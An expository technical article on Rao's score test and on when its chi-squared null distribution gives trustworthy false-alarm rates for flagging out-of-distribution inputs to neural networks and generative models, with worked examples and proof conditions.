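# Score tests for flagging unusual inputs, and when their chi-squared null distribution can be trusted

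## What does a score test ask about a new input?

A score test checks whether a set of observations fits particular values of a model's parameters. It measures the slope of the model's log-likelihood at those values and rejects them if the slope is further from zero than chance would plausibly explain. The statistician C. R. Rao introduced the test in 1948, and statisticians first used it on models with a handful of parameters. In the early 2020s, several groups of machine-learning researchers began computing the same statistic for neural networks with millions of weights, to flag inputs unlike the network's training data. Under Rao's conditions, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, so users can know in advance how often the test will raise a false alarm, but neural networks may not fully meet several of those conditions.

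### A model with one unknown mean

A parametric model is a family of probability distributions, one for each value of a parameter θ. Suppose a laboratory instrument gives readings x that follow a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and known variance σ². For each θ, the model has a density p(x; θ), which is high for readings near θ and low for distant ones. When the data are fixed and θ varies, the same formula gives the likelihood of θ. Its logarithm is easier to work with because the log-likelihoods of independent readings add up. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the parameter value under which the training data are most probable, which in this example is the average of the readings.

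The score is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters. For one reading the log-likelihood is −(x − θ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so the score is

(x − θ)/σ².

A reading above θ has a positive score, which means that a slightly larger θ would make that reading more probable. A reading below θ pulls the other way. At the maximum-likelihood estimate the pulls cancel, and the scores of the training data sum to zero. (Papers on diffusion models, a class of image generators, use the word "score" for the gradient with respect to the input x. That is a different quantity.)

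Likelihood theory relies heavily on two properties of the score, which *Score and information* (Breheny, 2025) presents both for this normal example and in general. When the data come from the model with parameter θ, the score at θ has mean exactly zero at any sample size. Its variance for a single observation is the Fisher information I. For the instrument, I = 1/σ², so a noisier instrument yields less information per reading. If a model has P parameters, the score is a vector of P slopes and I is its P × P covariance matrix. For n independent observations, the information is nI.

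The score statistic combines these pieces. Let θ₀ be the fitted parameter value and U the sum of the scores of n new observations at θ₀. Then

S = Uᵀ(nI)⁻¹U,

the squared length of the summed score, measured with the inverse Fisher information. For the instrument this reduces to n(x̄ − θ₀)²/σ², where x̄ is the average of the new readings. With θ₀ = 10 and σ = 2, a single new reading of 15 has a score of 1.25 and S = 1.25²/0.25 = 6.25, the square of its distance from the mean in standard deviations. Four new readings that average 12 give S = 4.

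### The flagging problem

*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who fits a model to m training examples that contain no outliers. The user then receives n new inputs and wants to know whether, taken together, they came from the same source as the training examples. Inputs from any other source are out-of-distribution (OOD). The hardest case is n = 1, where the user must judge a single input, and most of the recent literature addresses this case.

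The null hypothesis is that a new input is not unusual. The user picks a test statistic that tends to be larger for unusual inputs and works out its null distribution, which is its distribution when the null hypothesis is true. The p-value of a new input is the probability, under that distribution, of a value at least as large as the one observed. A user who flags every input with a p-value below 0.01 will flag 1% of normal inputs, but only if the null distribution is right. This percentage is called the false-alarm rate. The power of the test is the probability that it flags an unusual input. Lowering the p-value threshold reduces both the false-alarm rate and the power.

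Most experiments in this field report the AUROC instead of these two numbers. The AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher test value than a random normal one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. It depends only on the order of the values. Doubling every value of S would leave the AUROC unchanged but make every p-value read from a chi-squared table wrong, so a good AUROC is no evidence that the false-alarm rate is what the user thinks it is.

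### Why low likelihood is a poor flag

A simpler method than the score test is to flag any input to which the fitted model gives a low density, as Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test ranks inputs by the ratio of their density under the OOD source to their density under the normal source. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that if the OOD source is uniform, the numerator is constant and the ranking depends on the normal density alone. Flagging low-density inputs is then the most powerful test.

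The rule failed badly on images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative network that computes an exact density for every image, on FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and then measured the likelihood of MNIST (handwritten digits). They reported bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The figure was 2.958 for the clothing test images and 1.833 for the digits. A second Glow, trained on CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), gave 3.464 for CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 for SVHN (photographed house numbers). These images have 3,072 pixel values each, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension corresponds to a density about 2^3,300 times higher for SVHN. PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, two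 other kinds of generative model, showed the same pattern.

Bergamin and colleagues measured this failure in 2022. Flagging low likelihood gave an AUROC between 0.08 and 0.26 for detecting MNIST digits across five models trained on FashionMNIST, and between 0.06 and 0.16 for detecting SVHN images across five models trained on CIFAR-10. Flagging high likelihood instead would work for these pairs but not in general, because the effect is not symmetric. A Glow model trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihood than SVHN images. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs are much like those in CIFAR-10, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.54, so flagging either low or high likelihood doesn't help.

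Part of the explanation is that probability is density times volume, and in many dimensions the volumes of different regions differ enormously. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, where the log-density is about 1,536 higher than at a usual sample. Yet practically every sample has a squared length near 3,072, so an input at the origin would be very unusual despite its high density. In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed the typicality test, which flags inputs whose log-likelihood is unusually far from the average in either direction.

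*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains why the trouble arises with simpler images. Simple images vary in fewer directions, so they lie close to a thinner region of the space of all images. A model can have a very high density there while placing almost none of its probability in the region. The paper's toy model puts a tiny share δ of its probability around a line and the rest around a sheet. The density is higher on the line than on the sheet once the thickness of both is less than about δ times their width. This also explains why such a model never generates the images to which it gives the highest likelihood.

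Since 2018, researchers have mainly learned more about where the failure occurs. For raw pixels, it has persisted in newer architectures. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 still gave SVHN the higher likelihood. *The Signal in the Noise* (May 2026) and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) still treated the failure as a known defect that new methods must work around.

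Low likelihood is a better sign of an unusual input when the model is fitted to learned representations instead of pixels. Ding and colleagues also fitted a diffusion model to the internal representations of pretrained image encoders. With the encoder DINOv2, ImageNet as the normal data and four OOD sets, flagging inputs with low likelihood achieved an average AUROC of 0.93, matching a leading nearest-neighbour method. The average was only 0.64 with a weaker encoder, MAE, so performance depends heavily on the encoder.

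The failure is rare in tables of numbers. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested 14 detectors on 47 tabular datasets. The plain likelihood of a normalizing flow (the model class that includes Glow) had the best mean AUROC, 0.86. They tuned every detector for its average AUROC on those same datasets, which inflates all the absolute figures. They attribute the difference from images to tabular data having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between features.

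A better model of the normal data would not by itself fix the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives an example in which normal data follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD data follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. Under the correct model of the normal data, low likelihood flags inputs far from 0 on both sides, although OOD inputs lie mainly on the right. Moving the model's mean far to the left makes it fit the normal data very poorly, but it becomes the best possible detector because low likelihood now singles out the largest values.

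### Re-encoding the data

A density also depends on how someone chose to write the data down. Let T be a smooth, invertible re-encoding that turns x into t = T(x), for example a change from one colour system to another. Stretching a region spreads the same probability over more volume, so the density q of the re-encoded data is

q(t; θ) = p(x; θ) / |J(x)|,

where J(x), the Jacobian determinant of T, measures how much T stretches volume around x. The stretch varies from place to place, and a re-encoding can therefore reverse which of two points has the higher density. Järve and colleagues illustrate such a reversal with a single monotone transformation of the number line. Their own optimality result inherits the weakness, because OOD data that are uniform in one encoding are generally not uniform in another.

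The effect is large for images. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) computed how much the bits per dimension of 20 CIFAR-10 images shift when their colours are converted from red-green-blue (RGB) values to hue, saturation and value (HSV). The shift ranged from 0.18 to 1.76. The average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under Glow was 1.07, so the choice of colour system could decide whether a likelihood threshold flags an image.

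The score has no such dependence, and the proof takes two lines. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives

log q(t; θ) = log p(x; θ) − log |J(x)|.

The re-encoding T does not involve the parameters, so the last term's derivative with respect to θ is zero, and the score of t equals the score of x. The Fisher information is the covariance of the score, so it stays the same, and so does S.

The result only compares two descriptions of the same fitted model. Training a new network on images converted to HSV will generally produce a different model with different scores. Dauncey and colleagues also caution that any assumptions about image similarity built into a network's architecture remain in its parameters, and therefore in the gradient.

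### Flagging as a test on the parameters

The ratio of two densities also doesn't depend on the encoding, since the factor |J(x)| cancels, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma that ratio is what an ideal detector would use. But nobody knows the density of the OOD source. Bergamin and colleagues therefore assume that the new inputs are independent draws from some member of the model family, with an unknown parameter θ′. Flagging then becomes a test of the null hypothesis θ′ = θ₀ against the alternative θ′ ≠ θ₀. The score is the rate at which the log-ratio of p(x; θ′) to p(x; θ₀) changes as θ′ moves away from θ₀, so a large score means that some nearby member of the family gives the new input a higher density than the fitted model does.

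Other classical tests address the same hypothesis. The likelihood-ratio test compares the log-likelihood at θ₀ with its maximum over all parameter values, and the Wald test measures how far the best-fitting parameters for the new inputs lie from θ₀. Both require a second fit to the new inputs alone, which means fitting an entire neural network to one image when n = 1. Bergamin and colleagues tried to approximate this fit for the Wald test with a few optimisation steps from θ₀, but the procedure was unstable. The score test requires only the gradient at θ₀, which the software that trained the network can already compute.

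Real OOD data need not come from any member of the family, contrary to the assumption, and the score test can then miss them. Suppose the laboratory instrument jams and returns exactly θ₀ every time. The readings are abnormal, but each has a score of zero, so S = 0, the least suspicious value possible. Bergamin and colleagues give the same example in many dimensions, where the typicality test does detect the fault. Making σ a second parameter would also expose the jammed instrument, given enough readings, because the family would then include distributions with a smaller spread. The model's parameters therefore determine which kinds of abnormality the test can detect. Changing the weights of a network with millions of them can alter its distribution in many ways, but there is no guarantee that any of these changes matches a given kind of OOD input.

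The assumption also changes the user's question slightly. The user wants to know whether the new inputs share a source with the training examples, but the null hypothesis θ′ = θ₀ is that they come from the fitted model. These are equivalent only if the fitted model matches the source exactly. Parameters fitted to m examples differ somewhat from the best values, and the model family may not contain the source. In either case, the scores of ordinary inputs can have a nonzero mean or a covariance other than I, so a test with a chi-squared threshold may flag these inputs at a rate quite different from the one the user chose.

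## What did Rao prove in 1948, and what does the proof need?

The chi-squared threshold comes from a large-sample theorem that Rao reached through two practical problems. A scientist named S. J. Poti asked him how to test whether a parameter exceeds a given value, as Prakasa Rao, Carter and colleagues recount in *C. R. Rao’s Foundational Contributions to Statistics*. Rao and Poti (1946) answered the question for a single parameter in *On locally most powerful tests when alternatives are one sided*. Later that year Rao went to Cambridge, where he bred mice in R. A. Fisher's genetics laboratory to map their chromosomes. Several experiments gave information about the same genetic parameters, and Rao had to check that they agreed before he could pool them, according to *Three Score and 15 Years (1948-2023) of Rao’s Score Test* (2024). This required a test for many parameters at once, which Rao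 (1948) supplied in *Large sample tests of statistical hypotheses concerning several parameters*.

### The best test for small departures

Rao and Poti wanted the most powerful test against values of θ just above θ₀. Any test rejects θ₀ when the data fall in some region. The false-alarm rate is the probability of that region under θ₀, and the derivative of that probability at θ₀ is the rate at which power grows as θ rises from θ₀. If L is the likelihood, each possible data set in the region adds L(θ₀) to the false-alarm rate and L′(θ₀) to the growth rate. For a given false-alarm rate, the best region therefore contains the data sets with the highest ratio L′(θ₀)/L(θ₀). This ratio is the derivative of log L at θ₀, so the best test, called the locally most powerful test, rejects when the summed score U is large.

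With several parameters, the best test depends on the direction in which they have moved. For a known direction δ, Rao used the statistic

(δᵀU)² / (δᵀ nI δ),

which is the squared slope of the log-likelihood in that direction divided by the slope's variance. A researcher who doesn't know the direction can take the one that makes this statistic largest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the maximum is exactly S = Uᵀ(nI)⁻¹U. S is therefore the strongest evidence against θ₀ in any direction. Searching over more directions turns up larger values by chance, so the threshold has to rise. For a 5% false-alarm rate it is 3.84 with one parameter and 124.3 with 100.

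### Why S approaches a chi-squared distribution

A simple null hypothesis gives every parameter a definite value θ₀. The proof for this case starts from the mean of the score. A density integrates to 1 whatever the value of θ, so the derivative of the integral is zero. Moving the derivative inside the integral gives

0 = ∫ ∂p(x; θ)/∂θ dx = ∫ [∂ log p(x; θ)/∂θ] p(x; θ) dx.

At θ₀, the right-hand side is the mean score of an observation from the model, so the mean score is zero. The score's covariance is I by definition. Scores of independent observations are uncorrelated, so their covariances add, and U has mean zero and covariance nI.

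The central limit theorem then supplies the shape of the distribution. It concerns sums of independent random vectors that share one distribution with a finite covariance. As n grows, the distribution of U/√n approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance I. Multiplying by the inverse square root of I turns this into

Z = (nI)^(−1/2) U,

whose P components approach independent standard normal variables. But S is just ZᵀZ, the sum of their squares, so its distribution approaches the chi-squared distribution with P degrees of freedom.

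Only the step that uses the central limit theorem is approximate. Each component of Z has mean zero and variance 1 at every n, so the mean of S is exactly P even in a tiny sample. The proof gives no comparable result for the upper tail, which determines the p-values. The normal distribution with known variance is an exception, because sums of normal variables are also normal. Buse (1982) shows in *The Likelihood Ratio, Wald, and Lagrange Multiplier Tests* that S then has an exact chi-squared distribution at every sample size. The p-values for the laboratory instrument with known σ are therefore correct even for a single reading.

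A coin shows how the approximation works for data that are not normal. Let x be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let θ be the probability of heads. The score of one toss is (x − θ)/(θ(1 − θ)), and the Fisher information is 1/(θ(1 − θ)). If θ₀ = 1/2, each head has a score of 2, each tail has a score of −2, and I = 4. Sixty heads in 100 tosses give U = 120 − 80 = 40 and

S = 40²/(100 × 4) = 4.0.

The chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of 0.046, but the exact probability that a fair coin lands on the same side at least 60 times in 100 tosses is 0.057. Most of the gap arises because the number of heads is a whole number, whereas a chi-squared variable is continuous. A user who rejects whenever S exceeds 3.84 rejects at 60 heads but not at 59, so the real false-alarm rate is 5.7% instead of 5%.

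Karl Pearson's goodness-of-fit test gives the same value here. It adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count, which gives (60 − 50)²/50 + (40 − 50)²/50 = 4. Pearson proposed the test in 1900, mostly on intuition, but it is also the score test for the probabilities of a set of categories.

### Null hypotheses that leave some parameters free

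A researcher may want to test the mean of the instrument's readings without knowing σ. The null hypothesis is then composite, meaning that it imposes r constraints on the P parameters and leaves the rest free. Free parameters that don't interest the researcher are called nuisance parameters. The score test now requires a restricted estimate, which is the set of parameter values that makes the tested data most probable while satisfying the constraints. The researcher computes S at this estimate, and the limiting distribution of S is chi-squared with r degrees of freedom.

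Rao obtained this number by splitting the statistic into two parts that become independent in large samples. At the true parameter values, S has P degrees of freedom in the limit. One part, with P − r degrees of freedom, measures how far the estimates of the free parameters are from their true values, and the other, with r, measures how far the data depart from the constraints. Evaluating S at the restricted estimate leaves only the second part.

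For the instrument with unknown σ, P is 2 and r is 1. Boos (1990), in *On Generalized Score Tests*, works through this case, where the statistic is

S = n(x̄ − θ₀)²/σ̃².

Here σ̃² is the average squared distance of the readings from θ₀. That average can't be smaller than (x̄ − θ₀)², so S can't exceed n. With three readings, S is at most 3, so a test with threshold 3.84 never rejects, however far the readings lie from θ₀. This doesn't contradict Rao's theorem, which concerns large n.

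Estimating nuisance parameters can also use up information. Suppose the researcher tests the parameters ψ and leaves the parameters η free, and let subscripts mark the corresponding blocks of I. A Taylor expansion that Boos gives shows that the score for ψ at the restricted estimate is approximately

U_ψ − I_ψη I_ηη⁻¹ U_η,

with both scores taken at the true values. The subtracted term is the part of the pull on ψ that a change in η could explain. The remainder has covariance n(I_ψψ − I_ψη I_ηη⁻¹ I_ηψ), which is smaller than nI_ψψ unless the two sets of scores are uncorrelated. A researcher who ignored the correction and used nI_ψψ would get values of S that are too small and would reject too rarely.

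Rao's own worked example comes close to the flagging problem. He compared the blood groups of 140 Indian Christian army cadets with those of 295 other Indian Christians, to see whether the two samples had the same gene frequencies. In the genetic model, two frequencies determine the probabilities of all four blood groups. The two samples therefore had four parameters between them, and equality imposed two constraints. Rao estimated the common frequencies from all 435 people and computed the score φ of one sample at that estimate. The other sample's score was −φ, because the two must cancel at the pooled estimate. With I for a single person, the statistic was

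S = (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) φᵀI⁻¹φ = 0.17,

where n₁ and n₂ are the two sample sizes. With 2 degrees of freedom the p-value is 0.92, so the samples agreed closely. Neither set of frequencies was known in advance, and the formula allows for sampling error in both groups.

The score test is also called the Lagrange multiplier test, a name that comes from constrained estimation. In *Maximum-Likelihood Estimation of Parameters Subject to Restraints*, Aitchison and Silvey (1958) based a test on Lagrange multipliers, which measure how fast the maximum log-likelihood under the constraints changes as a constraint shifts. At the restricted estimate, the score is a linear combination of the multipliers, so testing whether the score is close to zero amounts to testing whether the multipliers are. S. D. Silvey introduced the name in 1959 and, as Arellano (2002) explains in *Lagrange Multiplier Test*, proved that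 the test is equivalent to the likelihood-ratio and Wald tests in large samples.

For about two decades the test attracted little attention. R. P. Byron brought it into econometrics in 1968, using it for systems of demand equations, and T. S. Breusch and A. R. Pagan published an influential exposition in 1980. *Three Score and 15 Years (1948-2023) of Rao’s Score Test* counts 980 citations of Rao's paper in 75 years, only a handful of them in the first thirty, though many papers use the test without citing him. Econometricians often wanted to check a simple regression model against complicated alternatives, and the score test let them do so without fitting the alternatives. By the time of *On improving the robustness and reliability of Rao's score test* (Godfrey and Orme, 2001), applied economists routinely reported such checks.

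### The likelihood-ratio and Wald tests

Let θ̂ be the maximum-likelihood estimate from the tested data and ℓ the log-likelihood of those data. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 2[ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ₀)]. The Wald statistic, from *Tests of statistical hypotheses concerning several parameters* (Wald, 1943), is (θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀ nI(θ̂) (θ̂ − θ₀), where I(θ̂) is the Fisher information at θ̂. Under a simple null hypothesis, both statistics have the same limiting distribution as S.

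Buse compares the three tests to ways of finding how far a point on a hill lies below the summit. Someone using the likelihood-ratio test measures the height at both places. With the Wald test, the surveyor stands at the summit and works from the horizontal distance to the point and the curvature of the ground. With the score test, the surveyor stands at the point and works from the slope there and the rate at which it changes. If the hill is a parabola, all three answers agree exactly, as they do for a normal mean with known variance. For 60 heads in 100 tosses they differ slightly:

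| Test | Statistic | p-value | Statistic if the parameter is the log-odds of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4.00 | 0.046 | 4.00 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.03 | 0.045 | 4.03 |
| Wald | 4.17 | 0.041 | 3.95 |

The last column uses log(θ/(1 − θ)) instead of θ as the parameter for the same coin. Only the Wald statistic changes, although the data and the hypothesis are the same. In *Score Test* (2005), a review of the score test's first half-century, Rao lists this among the Wald test's defects. He also notes that the score test still works when θ₀ is at the edge of the permitted range, where the likelihood-ratio test does not apply.

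Under a simple null hypothesis, the score test doesn't require fitting the parameters to the new data to find θ̂. *Robust statistical inference for accelerated life-tests with one-shot devices under log-logistic distributions* (2025) counts this among the greatest advantages of tests of this type. In effect, the test replaces the fit with one step from θ₀. *Detection of weak signals under arbitrary noise distributions* (2026) derives S from an approximate parameter estimate, found by treating the log-likelihood as a parabola around θ₀. This estimate is θ₀ + (nI)⁻¹U, and S is its squared distance from θ₀ relative to its expected variance. For the coin, the estimate is 0.5 + 40/400 = 0.6, which happens to be the exact maximum-likelihood estimate.

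### How S behaves when the null hypothesis is false

Suppose the new data come from the same model family but with a parameter θ′ close to θ₀. The mean score at θ₀ is then no longer zero but approximately I(θ′ − θ₀). The components of Z still have variances close to 1, but they have nonzero means. A sum of squares of P independent normal variables with variance 1 and nonzero means follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution with P degrees of freedom. It depends on the means only through the sum of their squares, the noncentrality λ, which here is

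λ = n(θ′ − θ₀)ᵀ I (θ′ − θ₀).

The mean of S rises from P to P + λ and its variance from 2P to 2P + 4λ.

In the formal result, θ′ approaches θ₀ at the rate 1/√n, so λ converges to a finite value. With a fixed θ′, λ would grow in proportion to n, and the power would normally approach 1. *Confidence Sets under Generalized Self-Concordance* (2023) shows that, for a broad class of models, the power of all three tests approaches 1 for departures larger than order 1/√n, but not for departures of that order.

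If the coin's true probability of heads is 0.6, then λ = 100 × 4 × 0.1² = 4, and the approximation gives a power of about 52% at a 5% false-alarm rate. With 100 parameters and the same λ, the power would be only about 9%, because S would also include noise from 99 directions in which nothing has changed. A test on every weight of a network is therefore weak at detecting a change that affects only a few combinations of weights.

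The approximation holds only for small departures, and S can fall again when a departure becomes large. Rao illustrates this with the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The score of a reading x for its centre θ is 2(x − θ)/(1 + (x − θ)²), which shrinks towards zero for distant readings. For 25 readings from a Cauchy distribution centred 2 units above θ₀, the average score is about 0.5 and I is 1/2, so S is about 12.5, far above the threshold of 3.84. If the centre is 100 units above θ₀, the average score is about 0.02 and S is usually near 0.02. The test therefore usually misses the larger, more obvious shift, which is a serious weakness for flagging unusual data.

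### What each step of the proof needs

The proof assumes that the new data are independent draws from the stated model at θ₀. The score's zero mean depends on the model being right, and its covariance nI also depends on the draws being independent. If a batch contains every observation twice, S is twice what the distinct observations alone would give. With one parameter and a threshold of 3.84, this raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 17%. Successive video frames could cause much the same problem because they are so similar.

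Moving the derivative inside the integral requires that the support, the range of possible observations, doesn't depend on θ. The uniform distribution between 0 and θ violates this. Its density is 1/θ, so its score is −1/θ for every possible observation, and the mean score isn't zero. As θ rises, the density falls and the interval gets longer, which keeps the total probability at 1. Moving the derivative inside the integral counts only the fall in density. The usual formulas for I also give different values. The variance of the score is 0, its mean square is 1/θ², and minus the mean second derivative of the log-density is −1/θ². If we take 1/θ₀² as the information, then S = (n/θ₀)²/(n/θ₀²) = n for every possible sample, so a test with the threshold 3.84 would reject every batch of four or more observations from the null distribution.

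The central limit theorem requires the score to have a finite variance. Rao first assumed slightly more than this and credited M. S. Bartlett with pointing out that a finite variance is enough when all observations share one distribution. The condition can fail when a model allows for contamination. Suppose a share θ of the data comes from a density f₁ and the rest from f₀. At θ = 0 the score is f₁(x)/f₀(x) − 1. If f₀ is a standard normal density and f₁ is a normal density with the same mean and a variance of 2 or more, the score has infinite variance under f₀. *Non-standard boundary behaviour in two-component mixture models* (2024) studies mixtures with infinite Fisher information, for which the score statistic, strictly speaking, does not exist. A statistic can still be computed by replacing I with the observed curvature of the log-likelihood, but one observation dominates it, and the usual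 normal approximation is wrong.

Computing S also requires inverting I. Suppose a model's mean is θ₁ + θ₂ and nothing else depends on either parameter. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the distribution unchanged, so the data contain no information about that direction. Because the two scores are identical, I has no inverse, and S is undefined unless the user drops the redundant direction. Neural networks often have this problem.

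Rao's theorem also holds P fixed while n grows. The exact variance of S shows why this matters. If q is the value of S for a single observation, then under the null hypothesis

Var(S) = 2P + (Var(q) − 2P)/n.

The chi-squared distribution has variance 2P, so the second term must be small compared with 2P. Var(q) can grow like P², for example when some observations have much larger scores than others in every direction. Then n must be much larger than P, so a test on a million weights would need far more than a million new inputs.

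For a composite null hypothesis, Rao also assumed that the estimates of the nuisance parameters are approximately normal in large samples, with variances that shrink in proportion to 1/n. The estimates must also maximise the likelihood under the constraints, because this removes the free parameters' contribution to S. If the optimiser stops early, some of that contribution remains.

In all these conditions, n is the number of observations being tested. If a network is trained on 50,000 images and then one new image is tested, n = 1. There is only one score, so the central limit theorem can't justify a normal approximation. The size of the training set matters only through θ₀, which the simple-null theorem assumes is fixed in advance, like the 1/2 for a fair coin. A fitted θ₀ has sampling error, which the theorem doesn't account for. If the user instead tests the same data that produced the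 maximum-likelihood estimate, the scores sum to zero and S is zero, however poorly the model fits.

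## Does the chi-squared distribution hold for a single input?

When a user tests one image at a time, S depends on a single score, so the central limit theorem does not apply. If the model is correct, S still has the same mean as the chi-squared distribution, but its distribution depends on the model and is chi-squared only in special cases.

### What one score guarantees

Let u be the score of one input, and let q = uᵀI⁻¹u be its value of S. The mean of q is P whenever the model is correct and I is invertible.

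Knowing the mean is enough to bound the false-alarm rate. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative variable with mean P reaches a threshold t with probability at most P/t. A threshold of 100P therefore flags at most 1% of normal inputs, whatever the shape of the distribution. But a threshold this high severely reduces the test's power. With 100 parameters it is 10,000, whereas the chi-squared threshold for the same rate is 136.

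The chi-squared distribution is exact for a normal model with an unknown mean and a known variance or covariance matrix. Re-encoding the data leaves q unchanged, so the distribution is also exact for log-normal data whose logarithm has an unknown mean and a known variance.

For other models, the distribution of S can be far from chi-squared. For one toss of a fair coin, S is always 1. Its mean is correct, but its variance is 0 instead of 2, and a test with the threshold 3.84 never flags anything. For waiting times that follow an exponential distribution with mean θ, S = (x/θ − 1)². The nominal 5% test flags 5.2% of normal inputs, but the nominal 1% test flags 2.8% and the nominal 0.1% test flags 1.4%.

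Dauncey and colleagues describe the gradient norms of a network's separate layers as chi-squared distributed, and they also test single images. The central limit theorem does not support this approximation for a single image. Their detector depends on the approximation less than a p-value would, because it estimates the joint density of the norms instead of comparing them with a chi-squared distribution.

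### A normal model with unknown mean and variance

The laboratory instrument shows how quickly the exact result breaks down. Suppose its standard deviation σ is now a parameter as well as its mean μ, and let z = (x − μ)/σ. The log-density is −log σ − z²/2 plus a constant, so the two components of the score are

z/σ for μ, and (z² − 1)/σ for σ.

For a standard normal z, the means of z², z³ and z⁴ are 1, 0 and 3. The components therefore have variances 1/σ² and 2/σ² and are uncorrelated. Dividing each squared component by its variance gives

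S = z² + (z² − 1)²/2 = (1 + z⁴)/2.

The mean of S is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, as it should be with two parameters. The mean of z⁸ is 105, so the variance of S is (105 − 3²)/4 = 24, while a chi-squared variable with 2 degrees of freedom has a variance of 4. Most readings give a smaller S than expected under the chi-squared distribution (the median is 0.60 instead of 1.39), and a few give a much larger one.

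| Nominal false-alarm rate | Chi-squared threshold | Actual false-alarm rate | Threshold that would give the nominal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.99 | 6.9% | 7.9 |
| 1% | 9.21 | 4.1% | 22.5 |
| 0.1% | 13.82 | 2.3% | 59.1 |

S has a minimum of 0.5, which it takes when a reading equals the mean. The chi-squared table gives that value a p-value of 0.78, so the reading looks ordinary. S also rises steadily with |z|, so the test ranks single readings in the same order as when σ was known. The extra parameter helps only with repeated readings. If a jammed instrument returns μ every time, n readings give S = n/2, and the 5% test flags the batch once n reaches 12.

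Adding parameters does not make up for having only one input. Suppose an input has D independent coordinates, each with its own unknown mean and variance. S is then a sum of D terms of the form (1 + z⁴)/2, with mean 2D and variance 24D, while the chi-squared distribution with 2D degrees of freedom has variance 4D. As D grows, both distributions approach a normal shape, but their standard deviations still differ by a factor of √6. For large D, the nominal 5% test therefore flags about 25% of ordinary inputs, and the nominal 0.1% test flags about 10%.

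### How batches repair the variance

Testing several inputs together brings the variance of S towards the chi-squared value. Let w = I^(−1/2)u be the standardised score, whose components have mean zero and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. For n independent inputs,

S = (1/n)|w₁ + … + wₙ|² = (1/n) Σ qᵢ + (2/n) Σ wᵢ·wⱼ,

where the last sum runs over all pairs with i < j. Let K be the mean of q² for one input. The variance of q is then K − P², so the first term has variance (K − P²)/n. Each product wᵢ·wⱼ has mean zero and variance P. The n(n − 1)/2 products are uncorrelated with each other and with every qᵢ, so the second term has variance 2P(1 − 1/n). Adding the two gives

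Var(S) = 2P + (K − P(P + 2))/n.

If q were chi-squared, K would equal P(P + 2), so the second term is the error that remains at batch size n.

For the instrument, K is the mean of (1 + z⁴)²/4, which is (1 + 6 + 105)/4 = 28. Since P(P + 2) = 8, the variance for a batch of n readings is 4 + 20/n, which comes within 10% of the chi-squared value of 4 when n reaches 50.

A user could estimate K for a network by generating inputs from the model, computing q for each and averaging q². The error term is at most 10% of 2P once n reaches

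(K − P(P + 2))/(0.2P).

The inputs must come from the model because the formula assumes that the null hypothesis is true. The check may need many draws, since a few large values dominate the average. Even for the two-parameter instrument, estimating K with a standard error of 10% takes about 16,000 draws. Passing this check isn't enough to justify chi-squared p-values, because distributions with the same mean and variance can have different tails.

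With many parameters, small differences between ordinary inputs can produce extreme p-values. A chi-squared variable with a million degrees of freedom has a standard deviation of 1,414, only 0.14% of its mean. An ordinary image whose S is 1% above the mean would be seven standard deviations above it, with a chi-squared p-value of about one in a trillion. If the standard deviation of q among normal inputs is 10% of its mean, K is 1.01P², and a batch needs about 50,000 inputs before the variance of S comes within 10% of the chi-squared value.

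### Why the far tail becomes accurate last

Fifty readings from the instrument are enough for a 5% test but not for a 0.1% test. For n = 50, numerical integration gives actual false-alarm rates of about 4.9%, 1.3% and 0.26% at nominal rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1%. An error of 0.16 percentage points would hardly matter in a 5% test, but it more than doubles the false-alarm rate of a 0.1% test.

Fang, Liu and Shao (2021), in *Cramér-type Moderate Deviation for Quadratic Forms with a Fast Rate*, bound this relative error. They assume that P is fixed and that very large scores are exponentially rare. Write the threshold on S as x². For five or more parameters, the relative error in the probability of exceeding it is at most

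C[(1 + x⁵)/n + x⁶/n],

where C depends on P and on how quickly the tails of the score fall off. With fewer parameters the first part shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/n. The theorem covers values of x up to a small multiple of n^(1/6), and the authors show that the relative error need not vanish for thresholds that grow as fast as that. The threshold on S must therefore grow more slowly than the cube root of n. For the two-parameter instrument, moving from the 5% threshold to the 0.1% threshold multiplies x⁶ by about 12, and moving to a one-in-a-million threshold multiplies it by about 98.

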